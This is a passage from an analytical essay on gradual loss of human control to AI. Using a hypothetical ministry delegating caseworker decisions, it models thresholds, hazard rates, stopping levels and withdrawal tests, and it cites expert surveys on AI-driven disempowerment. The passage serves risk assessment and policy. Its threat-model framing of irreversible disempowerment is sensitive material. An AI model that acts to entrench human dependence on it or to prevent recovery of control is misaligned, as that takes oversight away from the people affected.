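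Even proof that doctors had permanently lost a skill would be weak evidence of whether a country could regain control of its hospitals. If a hospital's doctors can no longer find growths unaided, it can hire others who can, and a government can order every hospital to stop using the AI. Regaining control mainly takes authority, and people can have authority over work they cannot do themselves. Skilled people can also lack authority. For example, a ministry might employ hundreds of excellent caseworkers, none of whom has the legal power to overrule the AI.

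A society can also restore lost skills in ways that an individual can't, such as bringing people out of retirement, learning from abroad or training a new generation from books. Recovery gets slower as the number of experts falls, and much harder once none are left. Suppose the ministry needs 600 caseworkers to decide claims by hand, and each experienced caseworker can train two recruits a year, who can then train others at the same rate. If it still has 40 experienced staff, it will have 120 after one year, 360 after two and more than 600 during the third. If it has only five, it will reach 600 during the fifth year. If it has none, it must first work out how to do the job from manuals and old case files.

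AI might speed up the training, but the study of the safeguarded tutor has not yet shown faster learning. Students who used that tutor did far better during practice but no better than the control group on the exam.

Competition discourages institutions from taking control back from AI. A doctor who practises without AI one day a week loses little, but a bank that takes its lending decisions back from AI may lose customers to banks that do not. A country that slows its economy or army by reducing its use of AI may fear falling behind a rival. Each might prefer that everyone went back, but still refuse to go first. Kulveit and colleagues describe this pressure, which can leave every institution that could start a reversal unwilling to do so, even when most people would welcome it.

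Aviation suggests how a regulator can help. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use autopilot less because they had come to rely on it too much. Advice to a whole industry puts no single airline at a disadvantage. Conditions were also unusually good, since every cockpit still had trained pilots and, as Casner and colleagues explain, licensing rules already required recent practice. Pilots who have not flown on instruments for six months must refresh the skill before doing so again. The advice reduced pilots' reliance on a tool, but they had remained in charge, so this is not an example of people regaining lost authority.

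Dependence also creates a problem of scale that tests of individuals do not reveal. Once decisions cost almost nothing, a government may create benefits that need monthly recalculation for every household. No plausible number of caseworkers could take over that work, however skilled. To return to human decisions, the government would have to abolish or simplify the benefits, and the people who receive them would object. The three Norwegian clinics did not have this problem when they stopped using AI, because their doctors went back to examining patients as they had before.

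### Switching the AI off to see who can cope

The most direct way to find out whether people can still do the work is to take the AI away for a time, but interpreting the result requires a good comparison. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a "skilling effect" as the quality of people's decisions after they lose the AI, minus the quality their decisions would have had at that moment if they had never used it. A negative value means the AI has left people less skilled, and a positive value means it has taught them something.

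A good test needs a comparison group that has never used AI, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a history of using it. A simple before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of AI with everything else that changed, as in the Polish study. People who have never used AI will become harder to find as it spreads, which is a reason to start testing early.

The ministry could pick ten of its offices at random and switch off their AI for three months. Every week it would send the same set of old claims, whose correct answers it already knew, to these offices and to a few that had never used AI. The first week would show the immediate loss. The following weeks would show how quickly people improve and whether they recover fully, which the studies of doctors, students and pilots have not measured. Recording how many claims each office gets through matters as much as recording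 its accuracy, because an office that decides every claim correctly but falls further behind each week has not recovered.

Such a test can make recovery look easier than it would be. If managers announce it, staff will prepare. If it covers only ten offices, those offices can borrow staff and advice from the others, which they couldn't do if every office lost its AI on the same day. The caseworkers may all have trained before the AI arrived, so their results are weak evidence of how the recruits who replace them would perform. A drill that repeats last year's faults may leave people unprepared for new ones, as Casner's pilots were. Wrong decisions during the test also affect real claimants, so officials will be tempted to keep it short and easy.

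A withdrawal test also cannot show much about whether people would be willing to stop using the AI permanently. The test happens only because someone in authority ordered it, and everyone involved knows that the AI is coming back. The minister does not permanently give up any savings, and the supplier keeps the contract. A ministry could pass every drill for ten years and still refuse to bring its caseworkers back when they were needed. Evidence about willingness has to come from cases where people reversed a decision even though they lost something by doing so.

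### When people can undo a wrong step

The case for further steps is stronger if people can reverse a crossing. Suppose the ministry's next step is worth 20 units if safe and has a 10 per cent chance of crossing a threshold. The expected gain is 0.9 × 20, or 18. If crossing is permanent and L is 300, the expected loss is 30 and the ministry should stop. If the ministry could undo the crossing, with a total loss of 60 including the harm done in the meantime, the expected loss is 6 and the step is worth taking.

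Usually the ministry will not know which case it is in. If R is the full cost of undoing a crossing and r is the probability that people would actually do so, the expected loss given a crossing is

rR + (1 − r)L.

With these numbers, the step breaks even when r is one half. To estimate r, an assessor can multiply the probability that recovery is possible, the probability that society could bear the burden if it is, and the probability that those in power would want recovery if both conditions held. Estimates of 95, 80 and 60 per cent give an r of about 46 per cent, which is slightly too low to justify the step. A withdrawal test that established the first two conditions for certain would raise r to 60 per cent, which is enough to justify it. But if the probability of willingness were only 40 per cent, r could not exceed 40 per cent, and no test of ability would justify the step.

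If people can return after crossing a threshold, they can learn about it by crossing it. *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold* (Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello, 2014) studies a manager who repeatedly chooses a pollution level without knowing where damage begins, and who can repair the damage at a cost. It finds that a manager following the best plan may cross the same threshold several times before ending the experiments.

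Suppose the manager knows that the threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.6. She tries 0.5, crosses the threshold and pays to repair the damage. The basic model would allow no second attempt, but here she can try again. She now knows that the threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.5, so she may try 0.45, and she may cross it again. Each attempt narrows the range, until the small remaining gain no longer covers the likely cost of repair.

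Groeneveld and colleagues measure experimentation as the difference between the best level of activity with learning and without it. Experimentation does not simply fall as repairs get more expensive. A likely reason is that the prospect of learning changes behaviour most when repair costs are intermediate, since a manager would choose a high level of activity anyway if repairs were almost free, and a low level if they were ruinously expensive. Experimentation also falls as the manager gives less weight to the future, because the knowledge is useful only in later decisions. When repairs are expensive, the point at which the manager should stop is the same with endless decisions ahead as with only two, so she can find it without planning far into the future.

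This model fits delegation only in part. The harm from its pollutant depends only on how much the manager releases now, whereas delegation can do lasting damage. If experienced caseworkers resign during each failed experiment, the second repair will cost more than the first. The manager also stays in charge after every crossing, with the same goals and the same power to order repairs. People who cross a threshold for loss of control may lose that power, so the model suits a single office under a working government much better than the government itself.

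Before it takes the next step, the ministry can improve its chances of regaining control later. Keeping some caseworkers on live claims makes it easier to go back. A law under which the AI's authority expires every two years unless parliament renews it would partly address the problem of willingness, since decisions would return to people without anyone having to order it. Parliament could still renew the authority routinely, especially if the ministry had let its caseworkers go.

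## Setting beliefs about where the threshold lies

The ministry's last calculation put the chance that the ministry's next step would cross the threshold at 10 per cent. To justify a figure like that, an assessor needs a belief about S, which covers how likely each level of delegation is to be the point of no return and how likely it is that no such point exists. Nobody has observed S for AI, so any belief about it is a judgement. Writing the belief down lets others check whether the figure for the next step follows from it.

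### Putting the belief into numbers

The simplest belief is uniform, with every level between 0 and an upper bound, U, equally likely to be the threshold. Delegation cannot exceed 1, so if U is greater than 1, the probability above 1 is the chance that the threshold cannot be reached. In the running example, U is 2, so that chance is one half.

Lemoine and Traeger point out that there are two equivalent ways to describe a belief about where the threshold lies. For example, a uniform belief between 0 and 2 is the same as believing that there is a 50% chance that a threshold is within reach and that, if one is, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

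This is convenient, but it uses U to set both how likely a threshold is to exist within reach and where it is likely to be. Raising U from 2 to 4 increases the chance of no threshold within reach from 50 to 75 per cent, and also halves the risk of the first step. An assessor with separate views on these two questions should set them separately.

Even in climate economics, the upper bound on the threshold is largely a matter of choice. Lemoine and Traeger set theirs at 4.27°C of warming so that the expected threshold would be 2.5°C, which they considered consistent with the political goal of staying below 2°C. They also tried bounds from 3°C to 9°C. *The optimal carbon tax with a tipping climate and peak temperature* (Wiskich, 2019) used 6°C because it was the midpoint of that range. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, lowering the bound changed the best policy more than raising it did. If the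 same is true of delegation, finding out whether the threshold could be close matters more than finding out how far away it could be.

### What a safe step rules out

If crossing the threshold causes prompt harm, a harmless step shows that S does not lie in the range just covered. The assessor removes the probability from that range and spreads it over the levels that remain, in proportion to what each already had. For a uniform belief, Lemoine and Traeger's formula for the hazard of moving from Q to a higher level Q′, up to U, is

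(Q′ − Q) / (U − Q),

or the size of the step divided by the range still unexplored. The hazard is zero if delegation stays the same or falls.

Suppose the ministry goes from 0 to 1 in ten steps of 0.1. The first step has a hazard of 0.1/2, or 5 per cent, the sixth 0.1/1.5, or 6.7 per cent, and the tenth 0.1/1.1, or 9.1 per cent. Judged from the start, each step has the same 5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, so the total risk is 50 per cent. Adding up the ten hazards would give 67 per cent, which is too high because each later hazard applies only if all the earlier steps were safe.

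The chance that no threshold lies within reach also rises as the ministry proceeds, from 50 per cent at the start to 67 per cent after five safe steps and 91 per cent after nine. Officials can therefore be right to grow more confident of reaching the end safely, even though each step is more dangerous than the one before.

Assessors also need to know whether a stated belief already accounts for the safe record so far. Suppose delegation is at 0.3 and an expert says there is an even chance of no threshold below 1. If she has taken the safe record into account, S is uniform between 0.3 and 1.7, and the next step of 0.1 has a hazard of 0.1/1.4, or 7.1 per cent. If she was describing her belief before any delegation, the upper bound U is 2 and the hazard is 0.1/1.7, or 5.9 per cent. Liski and Salanié define their starting belief in the second way, but an expert answering a survey today probably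 has the first in mind.

### When safe steps make the next one look safer

The hazard rises in this example because of the shape of the belief. Liski and Salanié assume that the hazard rate never falls as the stock grows, but it can fall under other reasonable beliefs.

Suppose there is an even chance that no threshold exists at all. If one does exist, the belief about its location is exponential with rate 4, which means that low levels are the most likely and the average is 0.25. The probability density at Q is then 2exp(−4Q), and the probability that the threshold lies above Q or does not exist is (1 + exp(−4Q))/2. Dividing the first by the second gives the hazard rate:

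4 / (exp(4Q) + 1).

It falls from 2.0 when Q is 0 to 0.48 when Q is 0.5. The table compares the two beliefs, assuming every step so far has been safe.

| Delegation so far | Uniform: hazard of next 0.1 | Uniform: chance of crossing before 1 | Exponential: hazard of next 0.1 | Exponential: chance of crossing before 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 50% | 16.5% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 33% | 3.9% | 10% |
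| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The two beliefs give almost the same risk for the whole journey, but under the exponential belief most of that risk comes early. If a threshold exists, it probably lies within the first few steps, so each safe step is good evidence that there isn't one. Five safe steps raise the chance that no threshold exists from 50 to 88 per cent.

Allowing for the possibility of no threshold is not enough to make the hazard rate fall, since the uniform belief also allows for it and has a rising hazard rate. The hazard rate rises wherever the density's proportional rate of decline per unit of Q is less than the hazard rate. The uniform density does not decline, so its hazard rate rises. The exponential density declines at a proportional rate of 4, while its hazard rate is never above 2, so its hazard rate falls.

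The choice between these shapes depends on how people would lose control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people because institutions need people, which suggests a threshold at a high level of delegation, when few people are still needed. The hazard would then start low and rise steeply. Someone who doubts that one loss of control leads to others, but thinks it would do so quickly if at all, has more reason to expect to cross the threshold early or never.

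A safe record does little to settle which belief is right. The chance of five safe steps in a row is 75 per cent under the uniform belief and 57 per cent under the exponential one, so an assessor who began by trusting both equally would still be nearly undecided. She could average them, weighting each by how well it had predicted the record. The hazard would then be 10.7 per cent for the first step and 5.5 per cent for the sixth, and stay near 5 per cent after that. She should still report the two beliefs separately, because a falling hazard can change the decision about where to stop.

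### What expert surveys can contribute

Expert surveys are the most obvious source for a belief about where the threshold lies, but they have covered other questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent. The audience at a public event at Harvard answered a similar question before the event began, and their median was about 50 per cent. They had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, which probably explains part of the difference.

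To turn such answers into a belief about S, an assessor has to guess what level of delegation people had in mind. Suppose they expected delegation to rise from 0.3 to 0.6 and spread their probability evenly over that range. An answer of 5 per cent then implies a hazard of 1.7 per cent for the next step of 0.1, and an answer of 50 per cent implies 16.7 per cent. If they expected delegation to reach 0.9, both hazards are half as large. The answers also cover extinction and sudden takeovers, so only part of the probability applies to gradual loss of control.

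Specialists disagree even more widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. It also finds that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety, so averaging their answers may not cancel out their errors.

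More careful methods have not removed the disagreement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in three rounds, showing them one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The experts gave an 18 per cent chance that, without new safeguards, AI-driven concentration of power would cause a catastrophe within five years. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a society could suffer that without losing any control.

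Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about how likely the extreme outcomes were, and that the lack of historical base rates made such estimates especially hard to calibrate. They also warn that people may find it easier to picture severe harm from an attack than from gradual social change. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked only 20th out of 24 for severity, but 8th when experts named the risks that concerned them most. One possible reason is that the severity scale missed part of what worried them.

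Expert panels have also underestimated the pace of AI progress, which is much easier to define than a threshold. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a survey that closed on 11 May 2026, in which the median expert expected AI to complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. METR had published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes three days before the survey closed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of them in September 2026 (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). These errors suggest that delegation could reach any given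 level sooner than experts expect, but they do not show which level is dangerous.

A better survey would ask experts about several levels of delegation, for example how likely it is that a future government determined to regain control would be unable to do so if the ministry had handed over 40, 60 or 80 per cent of its authority over consequential decisions. Suppose an expert answered 5, 15 and 40 per cent. If the ministry had reached 0.4 safely, moving to 0.6 would have a hazard of 10/95, or 10.5 per cent. If that step was also safe, moving to 0.8 would have a hazard of 25/85, or 29 per cent.

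Experts can answer conditional questions of this kind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. A survey could ask about different levels of delegation in the same way. It should also specify the speed of AI progress, because experts evidently think it matters.

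Economists who model the risk from AI face the same shortage of evidence. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes its own probabilities as "rough numerical guesses", then examines how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. The ministry could similarly calculate the hazard at which a step breaks even. If the step is worth 20 units when safe and L is 300, that hazard is 20/320, or one in sixteen. Experts may find it easier to say whether the hazard is above or below one in sixteen than to estimate it.

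### What models and history can contribute

A simulation model can show how a threshold might arise, but its estimate of where the threshold lies is trustworthy only if evidence supports the model's mechanism. Park and colleagues compared their model with three smooth alternatives on seven average mathematics scores from OECD countries. Their model fitted best, but it beat a smooth logistic decline by only 1.7 points on AIC, a measure that balances fit against complexity. Statisticians usually treat a difference of less than 2 as weak evidence.

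In any case, that comparison did not test for a threshold. Park and colleagues took the spread of technology from historical data instead of letting delegation respond to lost skill, and that response creates the threshold in their full model.

Their range for the critical AI capability, 0.82 to 0.92, shows only how the result changes with one model's settings. It doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong, so treating it as a range of beliefs about S would also be a mistake.

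Models can also make a threshold look too far away. Li and colleagues describe a model of a coral reef in which fish alone are enough to produce a tipping point, but interactions among fish, coral and algae affect where it lies. A manager who ignored those interactions could think the threshold was further away than it is. A model of one ministry could also place the threshold too far away if it left out the courts, suppliers and other ministries that depend on the same AI.

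Historical analogies have a different weakness, since people can choose the cases that suit them. Park and colleagues compare dependence on AI with Roman slave economies, which they call catastrophic, and with *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside insects and has lost about 87 per cent of its ancestral genes. They also discuss calculators, which they consider safe. *Buchnera* shows that dependence can become irreversible, but this took more than 200 million years, and bacteria, unlike people, cannot relearn lost functions from written instructions. None of these cases includes a measured level of delegation at which recovery became impossible.

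History would be more useful for estimating whether a threshold exists. An assessor could list past cases in which societies handed over important work, including the uneventful ones, and count how often they tried to take it back and failed. The list would have to include failures to recover authority as well as skill. But the count would be weak evidence about AI if AI can replace people in most kinds of work at once, which no earlier technology could do. Lemoine and Traeger face a similar problem with the climate, where there is no record of a recent crossing. They call beliefs about such thresholds "guesstimates", and separately consider how a planner who dislikes unknown probabilities might respond.

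### Long records and convenient scales

If an AI has decided ten million claims without a serious problem, all at a delegation level of 0.5, then in the basic model those decisions provide no more evidence about 0.6 than the first safe arrival at 0.5 did. The number of decisions matters only for estimating a state hazard, so an official can't use it to argue that giving the AI more authority is safe.

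A record of safe steps is even weaker evidence about the threshold if harm takes time to appear. Liski and Salanié argue that it is unrealistic in most situations to assume the threshold lies above the current level, because a catastrophe may already be under way. Wiskich compares a planner who learns immediately whether a step has crossed the threshold with one who never finds out. The second planner can't use a run of apparently safe steps to rule out any location for the threshold.

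Another common mistake is to express ignorance as a uniform belief without justifying the choice of scale. Suppose an assessor used METR's time horizon in place of Q. Kinniment and colleagues put the longest horizon at 27 hours, and the assessor believes that control will become unrecoverable somewhere between that and 1,728 hours, which is six doublings later and about a working year. If she treats every hour as equally likely, the next doubling has a hazard of 27/1,701, or 1.6 per cent. If she treats every doubling as equally likely, the hazard is one in six, or 16.7 per cent. The second estimate is about ten times the first, although both rest on the same information.

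The same problem can arise with Q itself. Suppose simple claims make up 60 per cent of the ministry's decisions but only 20 per cent of the money it pays out. If Q starts at 0 and U is 2, handing over all the simple claims has a hazard of 30 per cent if Q is measured in decisions and 10 per cent if it is measured in money. A uniform belief is reasonable only on a scale where equal steps seem equally likely to destroy the ability to recover, and the assessor has to argue for that scale.

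She can avoid some of this difficulty by asking experts about events instead of numbers. They could estimate the chance that control could still be recovered after the ministry had lost its last caseworker able to decide a claim by hand, or after the courts had begun to rely on the same AI to hear appeals. Those estimates don't depend on how the ministry measures delegation.

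## Calculating where to stop

The ministry can calculate the hazard of its next step from its belief about where the threshold lies. To decide whether to take that step, it also needs to know what it would gain if all went well and what it would lose by crossing. From these it can work out its stopping level, beyond which the gain from going further is less than the expected loss. The calculation uses the basic model, in which the threshold doesn't move and crossing it causes prompt and permanent harm.

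### Weighing one small step

Suppose delegation has reached Q and nothing has gone wrong. Let g(Q) be the marginal gain, which is the benefit per unit of further delegation, and h(Q) the hazard rate. If the ministry raises delegation by a small amount, dQ, it gains g(Q)dQ and has a chance of h(Q)dQ of losing L. The amount dQ appears on both sides and cancels, so the step is worth taking if

g(Q) > h(Q)L.

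Strictly, the ministry would also lose part of the step's gain if it crossed the threshold. For a small step, both the chance of crossing and the amount lost are small, so the loss can be left out of the calculation.

Liski and Salanié use the same condition. Their marginal gain is the immediate benefit of moving plus the discounted effect of being at the new level in every later year. L must also include the losses in all later years, discounted in the same way. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a step that saves 0.3 units a year for ever is worth 6 units, and an L of 60 is the same as losing 3 units a year for ever. An assessor will stop too early if they compare one year's savings with a permanent loss, and will go too far if they compare permanent savings with a single year's loss.

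*Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management* (Tsur and Zemel, 1994) derives the condition by comparing two plans for an underground reservoir. If the water falls below some unknown level, salt water may enter and ruin the supply. Under the first plan, the manager pumps out only as much water as is naturally replaced. Under the second, she pumps slightly more for a short time, then holds the water at its new, lower level. The second plan yields some extra water now, but it makes later pumping more expensive and carries a small risk of ruin. If the second plan is still better, the current level cannot be the right place to stop. The manager can make this comparison at any level without first working out her best plan for the whole future.

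### The ministry's stopping level

In the running example, the first decisions the ministry hands over save the most, because they are simple and numerous, and the last ones save almost nothing. The marginal gain is 100(1 − Q), which falls steadily from 100 at the start to 0 at full delegation. Without a threshold, the ministry would delegate everything (Q = 1) and gain 50 units in total.

L is 60 and U is 2, as before, so the hazard rate is 1/(2 − Q). The ministry should stop where

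100(1 − Q) = 60/(2 − Q), or (1 − Q)(2 − Q) = 0.6.

The solution between 0 and 1 is 0.578.

Steps of 0.1 give nearly the same stopping point. The first step is worth 9.5 units and has a hazard of 5 per cent, for an expected loss of 3 units. The sixth step, from 0.5 to 0.6, is worth 4.5 units against an expected loss of 4. The seventh is worth only 3.5 against an expected loss of 4.3, so the ministry should stop at 0.6, more because the gain from each step shrinks than because the hazard rises.

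The ministry can also put a value on a whole plan. If it intends to stop at level q, the expected value is

W(q) = ∫₀^q [1 − F(x)] g(x) dx − L·F(q).

The first term adds up the gains, counting each one only if the ministry has not already crossed the threshold. The second is the loss multiplied by the chance that the threshold lies at or below q. W(q) is highest at the stopping level, where it equals 18.6 units, the difference between expected gains of 36.0 and an expected loss of 17.3 before rounding. If the ministry went to 1 regardless, it would expect to gain 41.7 units and lose 30, a net gain of 11.7.

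If the ministry knew where the threshold was, its expected value would be 41.7. It would collect the same gains as the ministry that goes to 1 regardless, but would always stop just short of the threshold and never suffer the loss. Not knowing the location lowers a sensible ministry's expected value by about 23 units. Of these, 17.3 come from crossing by accident and 5.7 from stopping at 0.578 when it could safely have gone further.

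A ministry that reaches 0.578 without crossing the threshold gains 41.1 of the 50 units that full delegation could bring, because the most useful transfers come first. But a ministry following this plan has a 29 per cent chance of crossing the threshold on the way. Whether anyone should accept that risk depends on L, which here is 60 units, only slightly more than the whole benefit of delegation.

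The table shows how the stopping level depends on U and L.

| U | L | Chance of no threshold within reach | Stopping level | Expected value of stopping there | Expected value of going to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 60 | 20% | 0.340 | 8.3 | −11.3 |
| 2 | 60 | 50% | 0.578 | 18.6 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 60 | 80% | 0.855 | 35.5 | 34.7 |
| 20 | 60 | 95% | 0.968 | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 0.829 | 32.6 | 31.7 |
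| 2 | 100 | 50% | 0.382 | 9.1 | −8.3 |
| 2 | 200 | 50% | 0 | 0 | −58.3 |

When U is 20, the ministry loses almost nothing by ignoring the threshold. When L is 200, it should not begin, even though there is an even chance that no threshold lies within reach. In general, the first step is worth taking only if L/U is less than the marginal gain at the start, which is 100. If losing control meant a loss of 10,000 units, U would have to exceed 100, so the chance of a threshold within reach would have to be below 1 per cent. For losses that large, the decision depends almost entirely on how sure people can be that no threshold exists.

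Someone checking another person's assessment can work backwards from the planned stopping point to the value of L it implies. When U is 2, stopping at q is best only if L is 100(1 − q)(2 − q). A ministry that plans to stop at 0.8 is therefore treating L as 24 units, less than half of what full delegation could bring. If its officials also describe a loss of control as a disaster, that description is inconsistent with the plan, and they should change one of them.

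The example keeps L at 60, but L may grow with delegation, because a ministry that has gained more also has more to lose. Liski and Salanié allow for this, and in Tsur and Zemel's reservoir model, crossing the threshold means losing all future income from the water. If the ministry would lose 60 units plus everything it had gained from delegation so far, it should stop at 0.414 instead of 0.578.

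### When to stay put

The ministry in the example starts from 0, but most organisations will first make this calculation after they have already handed over a good deal. Tsur and Zemel worked out what such organisations should do, and Liski and Salanié later proved the result under weaker assumptions. The answer depends on the stopping level, which is 0.578 in the example, and the level that would be best if there were no threshold, which is 1. A planner below the stopping level should go up to it, one between the two levels should stay where she is, and one above the higher level should come down to that level.

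The ministry cannot go above 1, so the last case does not arise in the example. It would arise if the benefits of delegation peaked at 0.8 and the ministry had reached 0.9. The ministry should then go back to 0.8, because the transfers beyond that point did more harm than good, but it would have no reason to go back further.

In the middle case, surprisingly, the ministry should stay where it is. Suppose it has reached a delegation level of 0.75 without harm. Delegating further would bring a benefit of 25 per unit of delegation against an expected loss of 48. But going back to 0.578 would reduce its benefit by 5.8 units without making it any safer, because in the basic model a level already reached without harm carries no risk. Li and colleagues give the same explanation for a harvested resource, where letting the stock recover reduces the benefits of harvesting but not the risk.

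Retreating for a while and returning later would not help either. Liski and Salanié (2019) argue in *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes* that a planner who retreats and then returns to the same level faces the same choice as before, because the highest level she has ever reached is unchanged and she has learned nothing in the meantime. If going higher is right when she returns, it was right before she retreated, and she has wasted the time in between.

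Two ministries with identical beliefs and values can therefore be right to stay at very different levels. One that has delegated 0.2 should go up to 0.578, while one already at 0.75 should stay there. The second ministry was still wrong to go from 0.578 to 0.75, because it took a 12 per cent chance of losing 60 units, an expected loss of 7.3, for a gain of at most 5.8. It was lucky to avoid the loss. Going back down would give up the gain without undoing the risk it took, and its luck does not make a further increase any more worthwhile.

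The range in which people should stay put can be wide. In Tsur and Zemel's numerical example of a reservoir, it covers just over 40 per cent of the distance that a manager would draw the water down if she could ignore the danger. In their later work on greenhouse gases, they contrast this range with the single best level to which a planner who ignored the risk would return from any starting point. The range exists because of the expected loss, so it would shrink to a single level if either L or the hazard were zero.

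The advice to stay put may fail if the ministry also faces a state hazard. In an illustration from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the pace of AI development under a risk of irreversible loss of human control, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to a chance of about 11 per cent over a year. With L at 60, a ministry that stayed put under this state hazard would expect to lose 6.8 units in the first year. If the hazard were smaller at a lower level, the ministry could have good reason to retreat. It might also have reason to retreat if harm took time to appear, because it could no longer be sure it had not already crossed the threshold.

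### When a bad first step leads to a good plan

Comparing the next step's gain with its expected loss is reliable if the gain falls as delegation rises and the expected loss does not, because the two can then be equal at only one level. *Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017), a study of shared resources that may collapse, proves similarly that if the hazard never falls as use increases, the levels at which a manager should stop form one unbroken range. When the hazard does fall, the comparison can give the wrong answer.

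The exponential belief from the earlier comparison, under which any threshold is probably close, is one such case. Its hazard rate starts at 2.0, so with L at 60, the first step has an expected loss of 120 per unit of delegation and a gain of only 100. A ministry that considered only that step would not start delegating.

But the hazard falls quickly as safe steps accumulate. The gain matches the expected loss at a delegation level of 0.15 and exceeds it from there until about 0.95. Judged from the start, a plan to stop at 0.15 is worth −1.3 units, stopping at 0.35 roughly breaks even, and stopping at 0.5 is worth 1.8. The best plan is to stop at about 0.95, which is worth 5.0 units, though going to 1 is worth almost exactly the same.

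Under this belief, most of the danger lies in the first few steps of delegation, while the benefits are spread over all of them, so a ministry that takes the first steps should continue long enough to gain the benefits. The worst plan is to take the dangerous steps and then stop, as a small permanent scheme would. Such a scheme is worse than either doing nothing or delegating almost everything, although officials torn between those two options may see it as a safe compromise.

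The curve is at its lowest at 0.15, even though the gain there equals the expected loss, which usually indicates a stopping level. Tsur and Zemel prove that a planner should never move to such a level and stop there. An assessor can avoid this mistake by calculating W(q) for every level at which the ministry might stop, instead of testing only the next step.

The case for going to 0.95 is fragile, however. The plan has a 49 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, and its expected value is only 5 units. If L were 71 instead of 60, every plan with any delegation would have a negative expected value, and the ministry should stay at 0. The best level drops from above 0.9 to 0 as L rises from 70 to 71, whereas under the uniform belief it falls only from 0.525 to 0.520. Nobody can estimate the harm from losing control to within a fifth, so under the exponential belief the ministry cannot rely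 on this calculation to decide whether to begin delegating. Expected values are also only averages, so a ministry that especially dislikes large losses would have good reason to decline.

An assessor who gives the two beliefs equal weight gets a more stable answer. With L at 60, the first step is worth taking under the averaged belief, and the stopping level is about 0.68. This is a good compromise whichever belief is correct. If the uniform belief is correct, stopping at 0.68 instead of 0.578 lowers the expected value from 18.6 to 18.2 units. If the exponential belief is correct, stopping at 0.68 instead of 0.95 lowers it from 5.0 to 3.7. Going to 0.95 when the uniform belief is correct would cause a larger loss, from 18.6 to 13.1.

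### One large step or many small ones

In the basic model, a ministry does not reduce its risk by approaching its stopping level in small steps. With U at 2, it has the same 75 per cent chance of reaching 0.5 safely whether it takes five steps or one.

Diekert draws a stronger conclusion from this. In his model, a manager uses a resource that refills completely in every period unless her use exceeds an unknown limit, in which case it collapses permanently. He calls the collapse disastrous, meaning that it is equally bad however far she overshoots the limit. He also assumes that the hazard does not fall as use increases. Under these conditions, she should test the limit at most once. If she increases her use, she should do so in the first period and in a single step, then stay at the new level if the resource has not collapsed.

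The proof has two parts. First, if she chooses not to move in one period, she learns nothing, so she faces the same choice in the next and should make it the same way. Waiting would only postpone any benefit. Second, splitting an increase into two steps leaves the total risk the same but delays the full benefit. Someone who values the present more than the future should therefore take the whole increase at once.

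How far the manager should go depends on what she already knows to be safe. In Diekert's numerical example, the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and her satisfaction is the square root of what she uses. If she values each period at 80 per cent of the one before, a manager who knows of no safe level should go to 0.42. One who knows that 0.2 is safe should go to 0.40, and one who is already at 0.385 or above should stay there. Diekert writes that "the more the decision maker knows, the less she wants to learn", because a manager with a high safe level has more to lose and less to gain from a test.

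Diekert acknowledges that few real resources follow this pattern of one test and then stability, and he gives two reasons for taking several steps. One is that a manager may be unable to move all at once. She then takes the largest step available in each period and ends up at a lower level than she would have reached in a single step. Lemoine and Traeger's climate model, for example, involves several rounds of learning, partly because an economy cannot replace its power stations and factories overnight. A ministry that has to build and test each system before using it is similarly constrained.

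The other reason to take small steps is that going further past the threshold may do more damage. Suppose the ministry loses 60 units if it crosses the threshold, plus 2 more for every 0.01 by which delegation ends up above it. If the ministry jumps straight from 0 to 0.578, the expected loss from overshooting is 16.7 units, which reduces the value of the plan from 18.6 to 1.9. If it takes six equal steps and stops as soon as it sees harm, the expected loss from overshooting is 2.8 units, and the plan is worth 15.8. The chance of crossing is 29 per cent in both cases, but with small steps the ministry will not have gone far past the threshold when it finds out.

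Overshooting probably matters for delegation. A ministry that discovers its mistake after handing over one more type of claim still has most of its caseworkers, even if it cannot fully recover, while one that handed over everything at once may have dismissed them all. Gradual delegation is also safer if the danger grows with the speed of change, or if people can reverse course after crossing the threshold and try again. All these advantages depend on what the ministry does between steps. If it follows a fixed timetable without checking for harm before each transfer, it can overshoot just as far as if it had handed over everything at once.

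## Estimating how much caution the threshold adds

The ministry in the running example stops at 0.578 instead of handing over every decision, so the possible threshold lowers its stopping level by 0.422. The same caution raises the gain the ministry requires before delegating more. Any gain would be enough without a threshold, but with L at 60 and U at 2, the gain must exceed 30 per unit of delegation at the start and 40 once delegation reaches 0.5.

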